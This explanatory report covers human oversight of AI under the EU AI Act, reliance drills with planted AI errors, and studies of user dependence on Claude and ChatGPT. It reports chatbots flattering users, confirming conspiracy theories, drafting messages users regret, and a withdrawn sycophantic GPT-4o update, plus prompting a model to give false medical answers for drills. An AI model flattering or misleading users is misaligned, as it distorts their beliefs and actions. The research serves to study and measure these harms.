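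Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not set a minimum success rate or require anyone to measure how often oversight succeeds. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 still demands more than EU data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and so seems to require only that a person take part. The paper adds that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" from which to derive a threshold. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the law focuses on providers and so neglects some causes of automation bias, including the context in which people work. For example, a provider can design a good screen for reviewing loan applications, but the bank decides how many applications each reviewer handles in a day.

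### Does oversight legitimise bad systems?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight, including the first draft of the AI Act. He argued that these policies depend on people catching an algorithm's errors, which most research suggests people can't do reliably. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges did override risk scores, but often to detain defendants the algorithm would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training and explicit instructions to verify had not eliminated automation bias.

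Green's larger complaint is that a human overseer makes a bad system easier to adopt. An agency can reassure the public by pointing to the overseer, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker with little power over the system. He cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of being arrested again. The court relied on the judges' freedom to disagree with the score.

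Green would require agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that people often need to override.

The AI Act addresses part of this objection. Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met, so a provider can't offer an overseer as a substitute for an accurate system. But this leaves overseers with the errors that the provider's own testing missed, which are probably the hardest to notice.

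People do catch errors in some jobs. Green himself cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its mistakes. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can verify at the time of the decision. Overseers have a better chance of catching errors when they can look up a citation or run a program. Green's objection doesn't show that oversight always fails, but he is right that anyone who relies on it should have to show that it works in that job.

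Human intervention sometimes makes things worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) mentions that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches because the flight computer does better without their input. The AI Act does not cover military systems, but the same problem can arise in civilian work. Being able to override a system improves decisions only if the overseer can tell when the system is wrong.

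Evidence since Green's article mostly supports him. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. Some decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, or from a model that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the biased model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both models' recommendations equally often.

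This is discouraging for a law that relies on making overseers aware of a problem. However, participants earned more if they picked applicants who performed well, and the discriminatory model was more accurate (about 92% compared with 85%). Many may have noticed the bias but followed the model because they expected to earn more. In interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override AI. The European Commission (2025), whose research centre ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

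*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists. Competence therefore helps, which is the assumption behind Article 26, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

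While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for compulsory randomised trials of human oversight as part of the approval process for high-risk systems. Article 14 does not require these trials, but deployers can run a smaller test of their own.

### How a reliance drill works

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose that organisations secretly put mistakes into the AI advice their staff receive and record who accepts them. They define overreliance more narrowly than most researchers, as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A planted mistake therefore has to be one that a competent person would not make unaided, but it can't be so obvious that everyone spots it.

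An investigator can edit the AI's answers by hand or instruct the model to mislead. When Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a false but convincing answer, it gave a narrowed valve as the cause of a heart sound that came from a hole between the heart's upper chambers. A deployer may be unable to alter the output of a product it has bought, so providers could help by building in a drill mode. Article 14 would let providers specify drills as an oversight measure for deployers to carry out.

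Hunter and colleagues imagine doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. As a drill, about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical error. The system blocks that email from being sent, and doctors can suspend drills when a message is urgent. The hospital should test the block thoroughly beforehand, since a failure would send false medical advice to a patient.

Drills during normal work give the most realistic results, but some work is too dangerous for them. Hunter and colleagues would run military drills only in a separate training environment. Medical schools can also teach students about automation bias without involving patients. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then practised in a web application with a built-in chatbot.

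Hunter and colleagues say little about consent. Staff can't know when each drill will happen, but they can agree to the programme in advance. An employer could explain how often it will plant errors, who will see individual results, and whether the results can affect anyone's pay or job. For high-risk systems, the employer could include this explanation in the notice that Article 26 already requires.

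Anyone who accepts a planted error should hear about it immediately, and the organisation should correct any harm. Hunter and colleagues also recommend a debriefing, because people may otherwise conclude that they should ignore the AI altogether. Some may become anxious about being tricked or switch to chatbots that their employer doesn't monitor.

A person who accepts the errors first gets a warning and may then be sent on a course on checking AI output. If many people accept them, Hunter and colleagues suggest changing how the work is organised, or removing the AI if staff regularly miss dangerous mistakes. This partly answers Green's complaint about blame, because the results can show that the problem lies with the job rather than one careless employee.

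### What nine accepted errors out of thirty mean

Suppose a clinic plants 30 errors and its staff accept nine. The acceptance rate, p, is 9/30, or 30%. With so few errors, the rate could easily have come out higher or lower by chance. One standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval is the Wilson method, where n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

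This gives 0.323 ± 0.156, or about 17% to 48%, so the clinic can't tell whether its staff accept one error in six or nearly half. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side, it would have to plant roughly 320 errors. For an 80% chance of detecting that a training course had halved the rate from 30% to 15%, it would need about 120 errors before the course and 120 after.

The formula also assumes that the 30 results are independent. If three doctors receive ten errors each and one of them accepts nine, the clinic mainly learns that this doctor has a problem, so it should spread the errors among many people. Drills can assess a department much sooner than an individual. At Hunter's rate of one draft in a thousand, a doctor who sends 1,000 emails a month would need two and a half years to receive 30 errors, while 30 such doctors would receive them in a month.

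Even an exact rate of 30% would not show overreliance as Hunter and colleagues define it, because staff might have made just as many mistakes without AI. To find out, the clinic could randomly assign some staff to answer the same 30 emails unaided. The table assumes that everyone who rejected a planted error then gave the right answer.

| Wrong answers without AI | Extra wrong answers with faulty AI advice | 95% interval |
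|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 23 points | 4 to 42 |
| 6 of 30 | 10 points | −12 to 31 |
| 9 of 30 | 0 points | −22 to 22 |

If unaided staff got only two emails wrong, the faulty advice probably accounts for about seven of the nine accepted errors. If they also got nine wrong, the drill gives no evidence of overreliance, although 30 emails are too few to rule it out. In that case, the staff may need more medical training instead of a course on AI.

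Few experiments on planted errors report this comparison. The mammography figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may reflect how much the right suggestions helped. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did include unaided people. On 122 questions where a model's confidence in its answer was low, people who saw its two most likely answers did much better than unaided people when the model was right, but no better when it was wrong.

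Hunter and colleagues propose a trial to test whether drills reduce overreliance, which they have not yet shown. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions. Some would work alone, some would have AI advice, and some would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. The researchers would count the questions on which the unaided group did better than each AI group. Where AI made no real difference, chance would still put the unaided group ahead on nearly half of the questions, so the researchers would also have to consider the size of each gap.

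The trial would also compare the overall scores of the two AI groups, to see whether the drill made students reject good advice. A workplace drill should also record whether people reject good advice, because otherwise someone who rejects everything the AI suggests will get a perfect score.

### Learning to spot the drill

Hunter and colleagues model their proposal on phishing tests, in which a company sends its staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. Large firms often run these tests themselves, while smaller ones hire specialists. Many employers are evidently willing to deceive their staff to improve security. But staff who become more suspicious of a good AI system may lose much of its benefit, while being warier of unexpected emails usually does little harm.

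Airport screening is a closer comparison. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then reveals the test after the screener has responded or missed it. Real weapons are rare, so without these tests, screeners would get little practice at finding them and managers would not know how many the screeners missed. The tests are safe because the weapon exists only on the screen and the screener can still inspect the real bag. A reliance drill is equally safe only if the system can stop the faulty output before anyone acts on it.

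In all three kinds of test, people may learn to recognise the test instead of the danger. A company may reuse the same few scam emails, and colleagues may warn each other. A weapon added to a screening image may have unnatural edges or come from a small set of pictures that screeners remember. Hunter and colleagues' prompt asked GPT-4o mini for a very short explanation. If a hospital used that prompt repeatedly, doctors might learn to distrust short explanations but still accept the model's real mistakes, which may come with long ones.

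Investigators can make staff less likely to learn to recognise planted errors by using varied mistakes that the system has really made. To check whether staff have learned to do so anyway, investigators could introduce errors from a new source after several months of drills, such as mistakes reported by other users of the same system. If staff catch 90% of the familiar errors but only 60% of equally difficult new ones, they have mostly learned to recognise the kinds of errors used in the drills.

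A more direct check is to have experts review a random sample of the work that staff approved. This takes far more effort, because most of that work is correct. If 2% of the AI's drafts contain a real error and staff catch 70% of these, about six in every thousand approved drafts will be wrong. If drills raise the catch rate to 90%, about two will be. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, the experts would need to review about 3,900 approved drafts from before the drills and as many from after.

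Rare drills also give people little reason to check. In the bookkeeper's case, a check saved her $5 on average but took $8 worth of her time. If her employer planted an error in one answer in a thousand, missing it would have to cost her $6,000 to make checking worth her time. With a planted error in one answer in fifty, $300 would be enough. But she would then see twice as many errors as the AI normally makes, so her results would probably overstate how carefully she checks when there are no drills. To measure ordinary vigilance, an employer should keep drills rare and pool the results from many people, but increasing vigilance probably requires frequent drills.

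## Claude: dependence measured in 1.5 million conversations

Anyone who runs a reliance drill has to know the right answer and have some authority over the people tested. Neither condition holds when someone at home asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner, but the chatbot's developer can search the transcripts for signs of dependence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this for Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, using a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from the consumer site Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

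### Three distortions and four amplifying factors

Sharma and colleagues studied dependence as part of a broader problem they call disempowerment. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could distort her beliefs by leading her to think the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by getting her to put economic needs before wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it could distort her action by drafting a public comment that doesn't match her view, which she sends because she is short of time.

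A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for distortion. For beliefs, they looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed doubtful claims or made things up. For value judgements and actions, they looked for users who left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude, whether or not its answers were good.

They also rated four "amplifying factors", conditions that might make distortion more likely but are not distortions. Authority projection means treating the AI as a superior whose judgement outranks one's own (some users called Claude "Master"). Attachment is a strong emotional bond with the AI, like that with a close friend or romantic partner. Vulnerability covers crises, isolation and other distress. Reliance and dependency means needing the AI to get through daily life.

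The potential for distortion rose with the severity of each factor. But the same model rated both from the same text, so a dramatic conversation may have raised both ratings.

### The scale for dependency

The scale for reliance and dependency has four levels. The examples are condensed from the instructions that the researchers gave the rating model.

| Level | Signs in the conversation | Example |
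|---|---|---|
| None | The AI is one tool among many, and the user functions normally without it | Someone prepares talking points for a pay review |
| Mild | Habitual checking or unease without the AI, but the user still copes | A medical student feels odd studying alone and worries because she can't use AI in the exam |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning without the AI, distress when it is unavailable, most problems go to it first | Someone returns three times in a day about a conflict with the boss because nothing else is calming |
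| Severe | Inability to function without the AI, extreme distress when it is unavailable, other support absent or rejected | Someone asks whether to get up, what to wear and what to eat, and describes this as an addiction |

The main test of dependency is whether the user can manage when Claude is unavailable. Long conversations, frequent use and affectionate language do not count as dependency if the user can manage without it.

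The levels are less distinct than the table suggests. One example of severe dependency is a person with depression who uses the AI every day and felt panicked during an outage, but still manages basic daily life and sees a therapist once a month.

The scale also leaves out most dependence at work. Heavy use for coding, research or learning counts as "none" unless the user is also emotionally dependent. Sharma and colleagues do not regard a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A programmer who can't find a bug without Claude would probably be rated "none" unless she wrote that she couldn't cope.

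### How a model rated the conversations

To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations in the main sample. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and those in which users showed malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one on all seven scales. When it rated the potential for distortion moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that distortion had occurred.

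Opus 4.5 then wrote short descriptions of what users and Claude had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without identifying anyone. The phrases in these summaries illustrate what users wrote but are not exact quotations.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 other conversations on all seven scales, using conversations from users who had sent Anthropic feedback. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Agreement on dependency was among the highest. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model discarded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

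But 50 conversations are too few to validate a rare rating. Opus 4.5 rated dependency as severe in roughly 600 of the 110,233 conversations it read, or about 1 in 2,500 of the full 1.5 million. If it wrongly gave this rating to 0.54% of the conversations it read, errors alone would account for all 600. To rule this out with 95% confidence, someone would have to read about 550 conversations without severe dependency and find that the model had rated none of them severe. The model could also have missed real cases, and it may share blind spots with the other Claude models whose conversations it rated. Sharma and colleagues caution that their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

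### How common the patterns were

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates, as shares of all conversations:

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
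| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three distortions at that level, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. If 1 in 2,500 conversations showed signs of severe dependency, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure, would have 40,000 such conversations a day. They expect rates to differ between providers, so these figures may not apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI has published its own figures for ChatGPT.

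About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion (nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's chart), compared with about 5% each for health and for society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

The summaries of severe dependency describe people who asked whether to shower or eat first, or who worried about reaching their message limit. Across moderate and severe cases, most people had some human support but found it inadequate. In about a quarter of these cases, other support had collapsed, so advising the person to talk to a friend would not have helped much.

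### Potential and actual harm

A conversation with high potential for distortion may do no harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor, who greatly influences what patients believe and do but is supposed to use that influence in their interest. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a letter to her sister may get one that says exactly what she meant.

The researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of actual distortion of value judgements. Where beliefs were distorted, people adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Where actions were distorted, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it.

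Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as a likely lower bound, because people who regret a message are counted only if they return to the same conversation and say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the model may also have flagged cases where no harm occurred. The researchers had tested its ratings of actual harm on only a handful of positive examples.

### What a single transcript misses

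Dependence is even harder to detect in one conversation, because it builds up over many. One of the scale's examples of moderate dependency is someone who discussed a partner in 15 to 20 conversations over three months. The rating model rated each conversation separately, so it could detect such a pattern only if the user mentioned it. Someone who asks Claude to make 30 small decisions a day, each in a new chat, and never mentions the habit could be rated "none" in every chat.

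The rate also doesn't show how many people are dependent. Suppose the average user has ten conversations a week and a severely dependent user has 50. If dependent users reveal their dependence in every conversation, a rate of 1 in 2,500 conversations means that 1 user in 12,500 is severely dependent. If they reveal their dependence in only one of the 50, the same rate means that 1 user in 250 is.

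Ibrahim and colleagues followed the same 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters with a flattering model, a neutral one or one that challenged them, or to a control group without AI. People who used the flattering model felt increasingly understood by it, although it had no memory of earlier chats. Their satisfaction with other people was 0.19 points lower on a 7-point scale than that of people who used the neutral model, but they spent about as much time with others.

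None of this would be visible in a single transcript. The changes were small, though, and finding other people slightly less satisfying falls far short of being unable to do without a chatbot.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Moderate or severe amplifying factors, especially vulnerability, also became more common.

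The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rise took several months, so the researchers doubt that the new models explain all of it. More of the later conversations were about risky subjects such as relationships, which accounts for part of the rise, but the rates also went up within those subjects. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude.

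The people who gave feedback, or their reasons for giving it, may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 400 complaints about failed tasks and 30 risky conversations. If better models halve the complaints, the same 30 risky conversations make up 3.75% of the remaining 800 ratings instead of 3% of the original 1,000.

Anthropic also reports that each generation of its models has been less sycophantic than the last. If so, the rise was probably not caused by models becoming more flattering, unless Anthropic's tests miss flattery in long personal conversations. These data are not enough to separate the explanations.

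### Why riskier conversations get good ratings

In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but people who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings.

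Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer, so the data don't show that users liked the risky part. But they do show that a developer who relies on immediate ratings will get little warning of these problems. Asking users a week later whether they were glad they had followed the advice would probably reveal more regret, although people who still held the false beliefs would presumably say they were glad.

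Ratings matter because developers can use them to train a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They created 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking Claude to make a personal decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected the one that the preference model scored highest.

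The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the preference model had more replies to choose from. It should have fallen if the model discouraged them. This preference model would therefore not have removed such replies, but it would not have pushed Claude strongly towards them either, although the thumbs-up data might suggest that it would. The result is approximate because the model that classified the replies sometimes treated identical advice differently when one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

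Experiments give better evidence about what attracts users, because the researchers decide who gets flattery. In both of the 2025 experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised people's stated likelihood of using the model again by 13%. In another experiment in 2026, which brought the total to 2,405 participants, they told some people that the advice came from a human. Flattery had much the same effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, whether they thought the advice came from a human or an AI. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

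The 13% may exaggerate the appeal of flattery. In the experiment with live conversations, the researchers had instructed the comparison model to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some participants may just have wanted to avoid more criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which. Of these participants, 54.6% said they would most want to continue with the flattering model. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

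The evidence that training on human preferences makes the problem worse is weaker, since Anthropic's preference model had little effect in either direction. Users may also want to use a chatbot again and still be able to stop.

### Reliance that a user would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic writes that Claude should avoid flattering people or encouraging excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in their genuine interest. The company considers reliance acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection".

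Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while encouraging other sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

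A standard based on what the user would think of their reliance after reflecting is better than a limit on hours or messages, because it doesn't restrict a contented user who has Claude write code all day. It is also harder to apply, since Claude has to judge what the user would think.

Some users have already reflected on their reliance on AI. The medical student in the scale's example knows that she will have to sit her exam without AI, so Claude should quiz her instead of explaining every concept again. The person who asks what to wear and calls this an addiction clearly doesn't endorse the habit, so Claude could suggest that he make the next small decision himself and report back. In an acute crisis, though, Sharma and colleagues think the user's immediate safety should come before concern about independence.

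Another of the scale's examples is harder to judge. A parent comes to Claude after every argument with her teenage daughter. She and her partner used to work through these arguments together, but she now finds Claude's advice more helpful. She seems to endorse her reliance on Claude, and she may be right to, but she may also have stopped giving her partner a chance to help. Claude could offer to help her prepare for a talk with her partner, which would be useful in either case.

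For borderline requests, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. The exercise also works for reliance. Suppose 1,000 people ask Claude to write a message ending a relationship, and 100 of them would regret sending Claude's words. If Claude first asks what they most want to say, and each person takes 30 seconds to answer, they spend a little over eight hours in total. If the question saves 20 people from sending a message they would regret, that is 25 minutes of users' time per person saved, which seems well worth it. For 1,000 requests for a spreadsheet formula, a similar question would mostly be a nuisance.

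### Where the standard falls short

Reliance can affect what people endorse. Many of the users who adopted false beliefs would presumably have endorsed the conversations that led to those beliefs. The Turkish students who used the hint-giving tutor would probably have endorsed it too, because they wrongly thought it had improved their exam results. A better standard would be what people would endorse if they knew how relying on AI had affected them, but often neither the user nor Claude knows what the effect was.

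Claude may also see too little of a person's behaviour to recognise dependence. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and can miss behaviour that develops over time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could periodically check in with users or remember what users value. Memory would help Claude notice that someone has asked the same question every night for a month. But it would also store more about people at vulnerable moments, and might make them more attached.

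Users and businesses can change some of the relevant defaults. Someone who only wants to vent can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, if there are no signs of risk. A business that builds a companion app can have Claude take on a relationship persona. Both changes are reasonable in themselves, but a dependent user is especially likely to want suggestions of professional help turned off. A single request to vent without advice is unremarkable, but the same request on the fiftieth night is more worrying, and Claude can't tell the two apart without a record of the earlier conversations.

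The user's endorsement is also not enough when other people could be harmed. The bookkeeper could reflect carefully and still decide not to check Claude's work, because her clients would bear most of the loss from an error. Her employer or a regulator has to address that risk.

Anthropic has promised to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in the system cards it publishes for its models. It could include two tests for reliance. The first would check whether Claude changes the kind of help it gives when a sentence such as "I have an exam on this next week" is added to an otherwise identical conversation. In the second, volunteers would look through a month of their own requests and mark those they wished they had handled themselves. Anthropic could then check whether Claude had treated those requests differently from the rest.

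## ChatGPT: emotional reliance as a test before release

Since October 2025, OpenAI has tested how new ChatGPT models reply to people who seem emotionally attached to them, and it reports this reliance test in its system cards. It introduced the test after two studies of ChatGPT's users and the withdrawal of a model that flattered people too much. The studies measured changes in users, whereas the test covers only the model's replies.

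### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants agreed to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A third typed, a third spoke to a voice version with a professional manner, and a third spoke to a more expressive one. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss a personal topic each day, an impersonal one, or whatever they liked. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

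Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The season or the holidays could explain both changes, because there was no comparison group without a chatbot. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the researchers first measured it after a week of use, so they could not tell whether it had already risen by then.

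After adjustment for time spent, people who typed ended up slightly more dependent than those who spoke, by 0.07 points compared with the professional voice and 0.11 compared with the expressive one. But people who typed averaged only 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the professional voice and 6.16 for the expressive one, and people who spent longer tended to become more dependent. If an expressive voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that effect, so the result doesn't show that a voice protects people.

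People who spent more time talking to ChatGPT also tended to be lonelier, have less contact with others and use it more compulsively. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial cannot show that longer use caused any of this. A breakup in the second week, for example, may make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this does not account for changes during the month. To test whether longer use causes these problems, they would have to limit daily use for a randomly chosen group.

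Unexpectedly, people who discussed an assigned personal topic each day ended up less dependent than those who chose their own, and among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. Developers therefore can't assume that people who use a chatbot for practical matters are safe from dependence.

### A small group of heavy users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed ordinary use. They wrote 25 prompts for a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, without any person reading the conversations. The analysis focused on people who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day.

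Among about 6,000 such users who mostly spoke English, most signs almost never appeared in most people's conversations, but for a small number of people, some signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over the following weeks, the emotional content of most people's conversations stayed level or fell, but for a few people it rose. An average over all users would hide these exceptions.

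Usage records can also be misleading. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where researchers assigned people to text or voice, text conversations were the most emotional. The difference in ordinary use probably reflects who chooses to speak to ChatGPT and what they talk about.

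### The April 2025 update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery, as the Claude data suggested. Small trials with users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed it.

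The episode is a good argument for fixed release tests, since people who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it as a fault. But a test for sycophancy does not cover emotional reliance, because a model can disagree with a user and still encourage them to give up their friends.

### What the model should do

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) introduced the new test and the guide behind it, which the company calls a taxonomy. The guide describes the signs of a sensitive conversation and good and bad ways to reply. For emotional reliance, it distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model that interferes with relationships, well-being or obligations.

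OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to state explicitly that they should support and respect users' real-world relationships. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models should not encourage relationships with users of any age that are exclusive or foster dependence. With users under 18, they should also refuse romantic role-play and never present themselves as a substitute for other people.

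In OpenAI's example of a good reply, a user says he prefers talking to AI over real people. The model thanks him and says that it is there to add to what people give him, not replace them, and that real people can surprise and challenge him. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question could help him understand the habit, but it also invites him to continue the conversation.

This standard is easier to test than Anthropic's, which depends on whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. A grader can see from a reply whether the model encouraged exclusive attachment. But people can become dependent without any encouragement, because the model is always available and never tired.

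### From 50% to 97%

The test consists of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. A language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%.

OpenAI had built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the first score was bound to be low and does not mean that half of ChatGPT's ordinary replies to attached users were harmful. The company separately estimated that replies that fell short of its guide had become about 80% less common in live use.

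Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the 95% drop in failures that the automated test measured between the two versions of GPT-5. Both figures could be accurate, because the comparisons involved different older models and perhaps different conversations. But the automated grader may also pass replies that a clinician would reject.

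Across the three sensitive subjects (emotional reliance, self-harm and other mental health emergencies), clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They disagreed about roughly one reply in four, while the grader gave a failing mark to only about one in 40 of the new model's replies on emotional reliance. Given that disagreement, a rise in the pass rate from 97% to 99% would not necessarily mean better replies.

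### Counting rare cases

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* estimated that millions of people show signs of either emotional dependence or plans for self-harm.

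The two percentages also give a rough idea of how often attachment shows in attached users' messages. If these users send as many messages as the average user, about one in five of their messages shows signs of it. If they send five times as many, only about one in 25 does.

The estimates are fragile because the condition is so rare. Let π be the share of users who are affected, s the share of them that a detector finds, and f the share of unaffected users that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged users who are really affected is

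s × π / (s × π + f × (1 − π))

Suppose 0.15% of users are affected, and the detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In a million users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Unaffected | 4,993 | 993,507 | 998,500 |
| Total | 6,343 | 993,657 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies more than 99% of all users correctly, but only about 21% of the users it flags are affected. Counting flags would give a rate of 0.63%, about four times the true rate.

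A researcher can correct for this only if she knows the detector's error rates very precisely. If she believes the detector wrongly flags 0.4% of unaffected users when it actually flags 0.5%, she will estimate that 0.26% of users are affected. If she believes it flags 0.6%, she will estimate 0.04%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly and that it has to tolerate some false alarms, but it gives no error rates for its detector.

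False alarms also accumulate among heavy users. If a detector wrongly flags one conversation in 2,000, someone who has ten conversations a week has a 0.5% chance of a false flag that week, and someone who has 100 has a 4.9% chance. Heavy users would look more attached even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues noted a similar bias in long conversations, because their classifiers flagged a conversation if any message in it showed a sign. They ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

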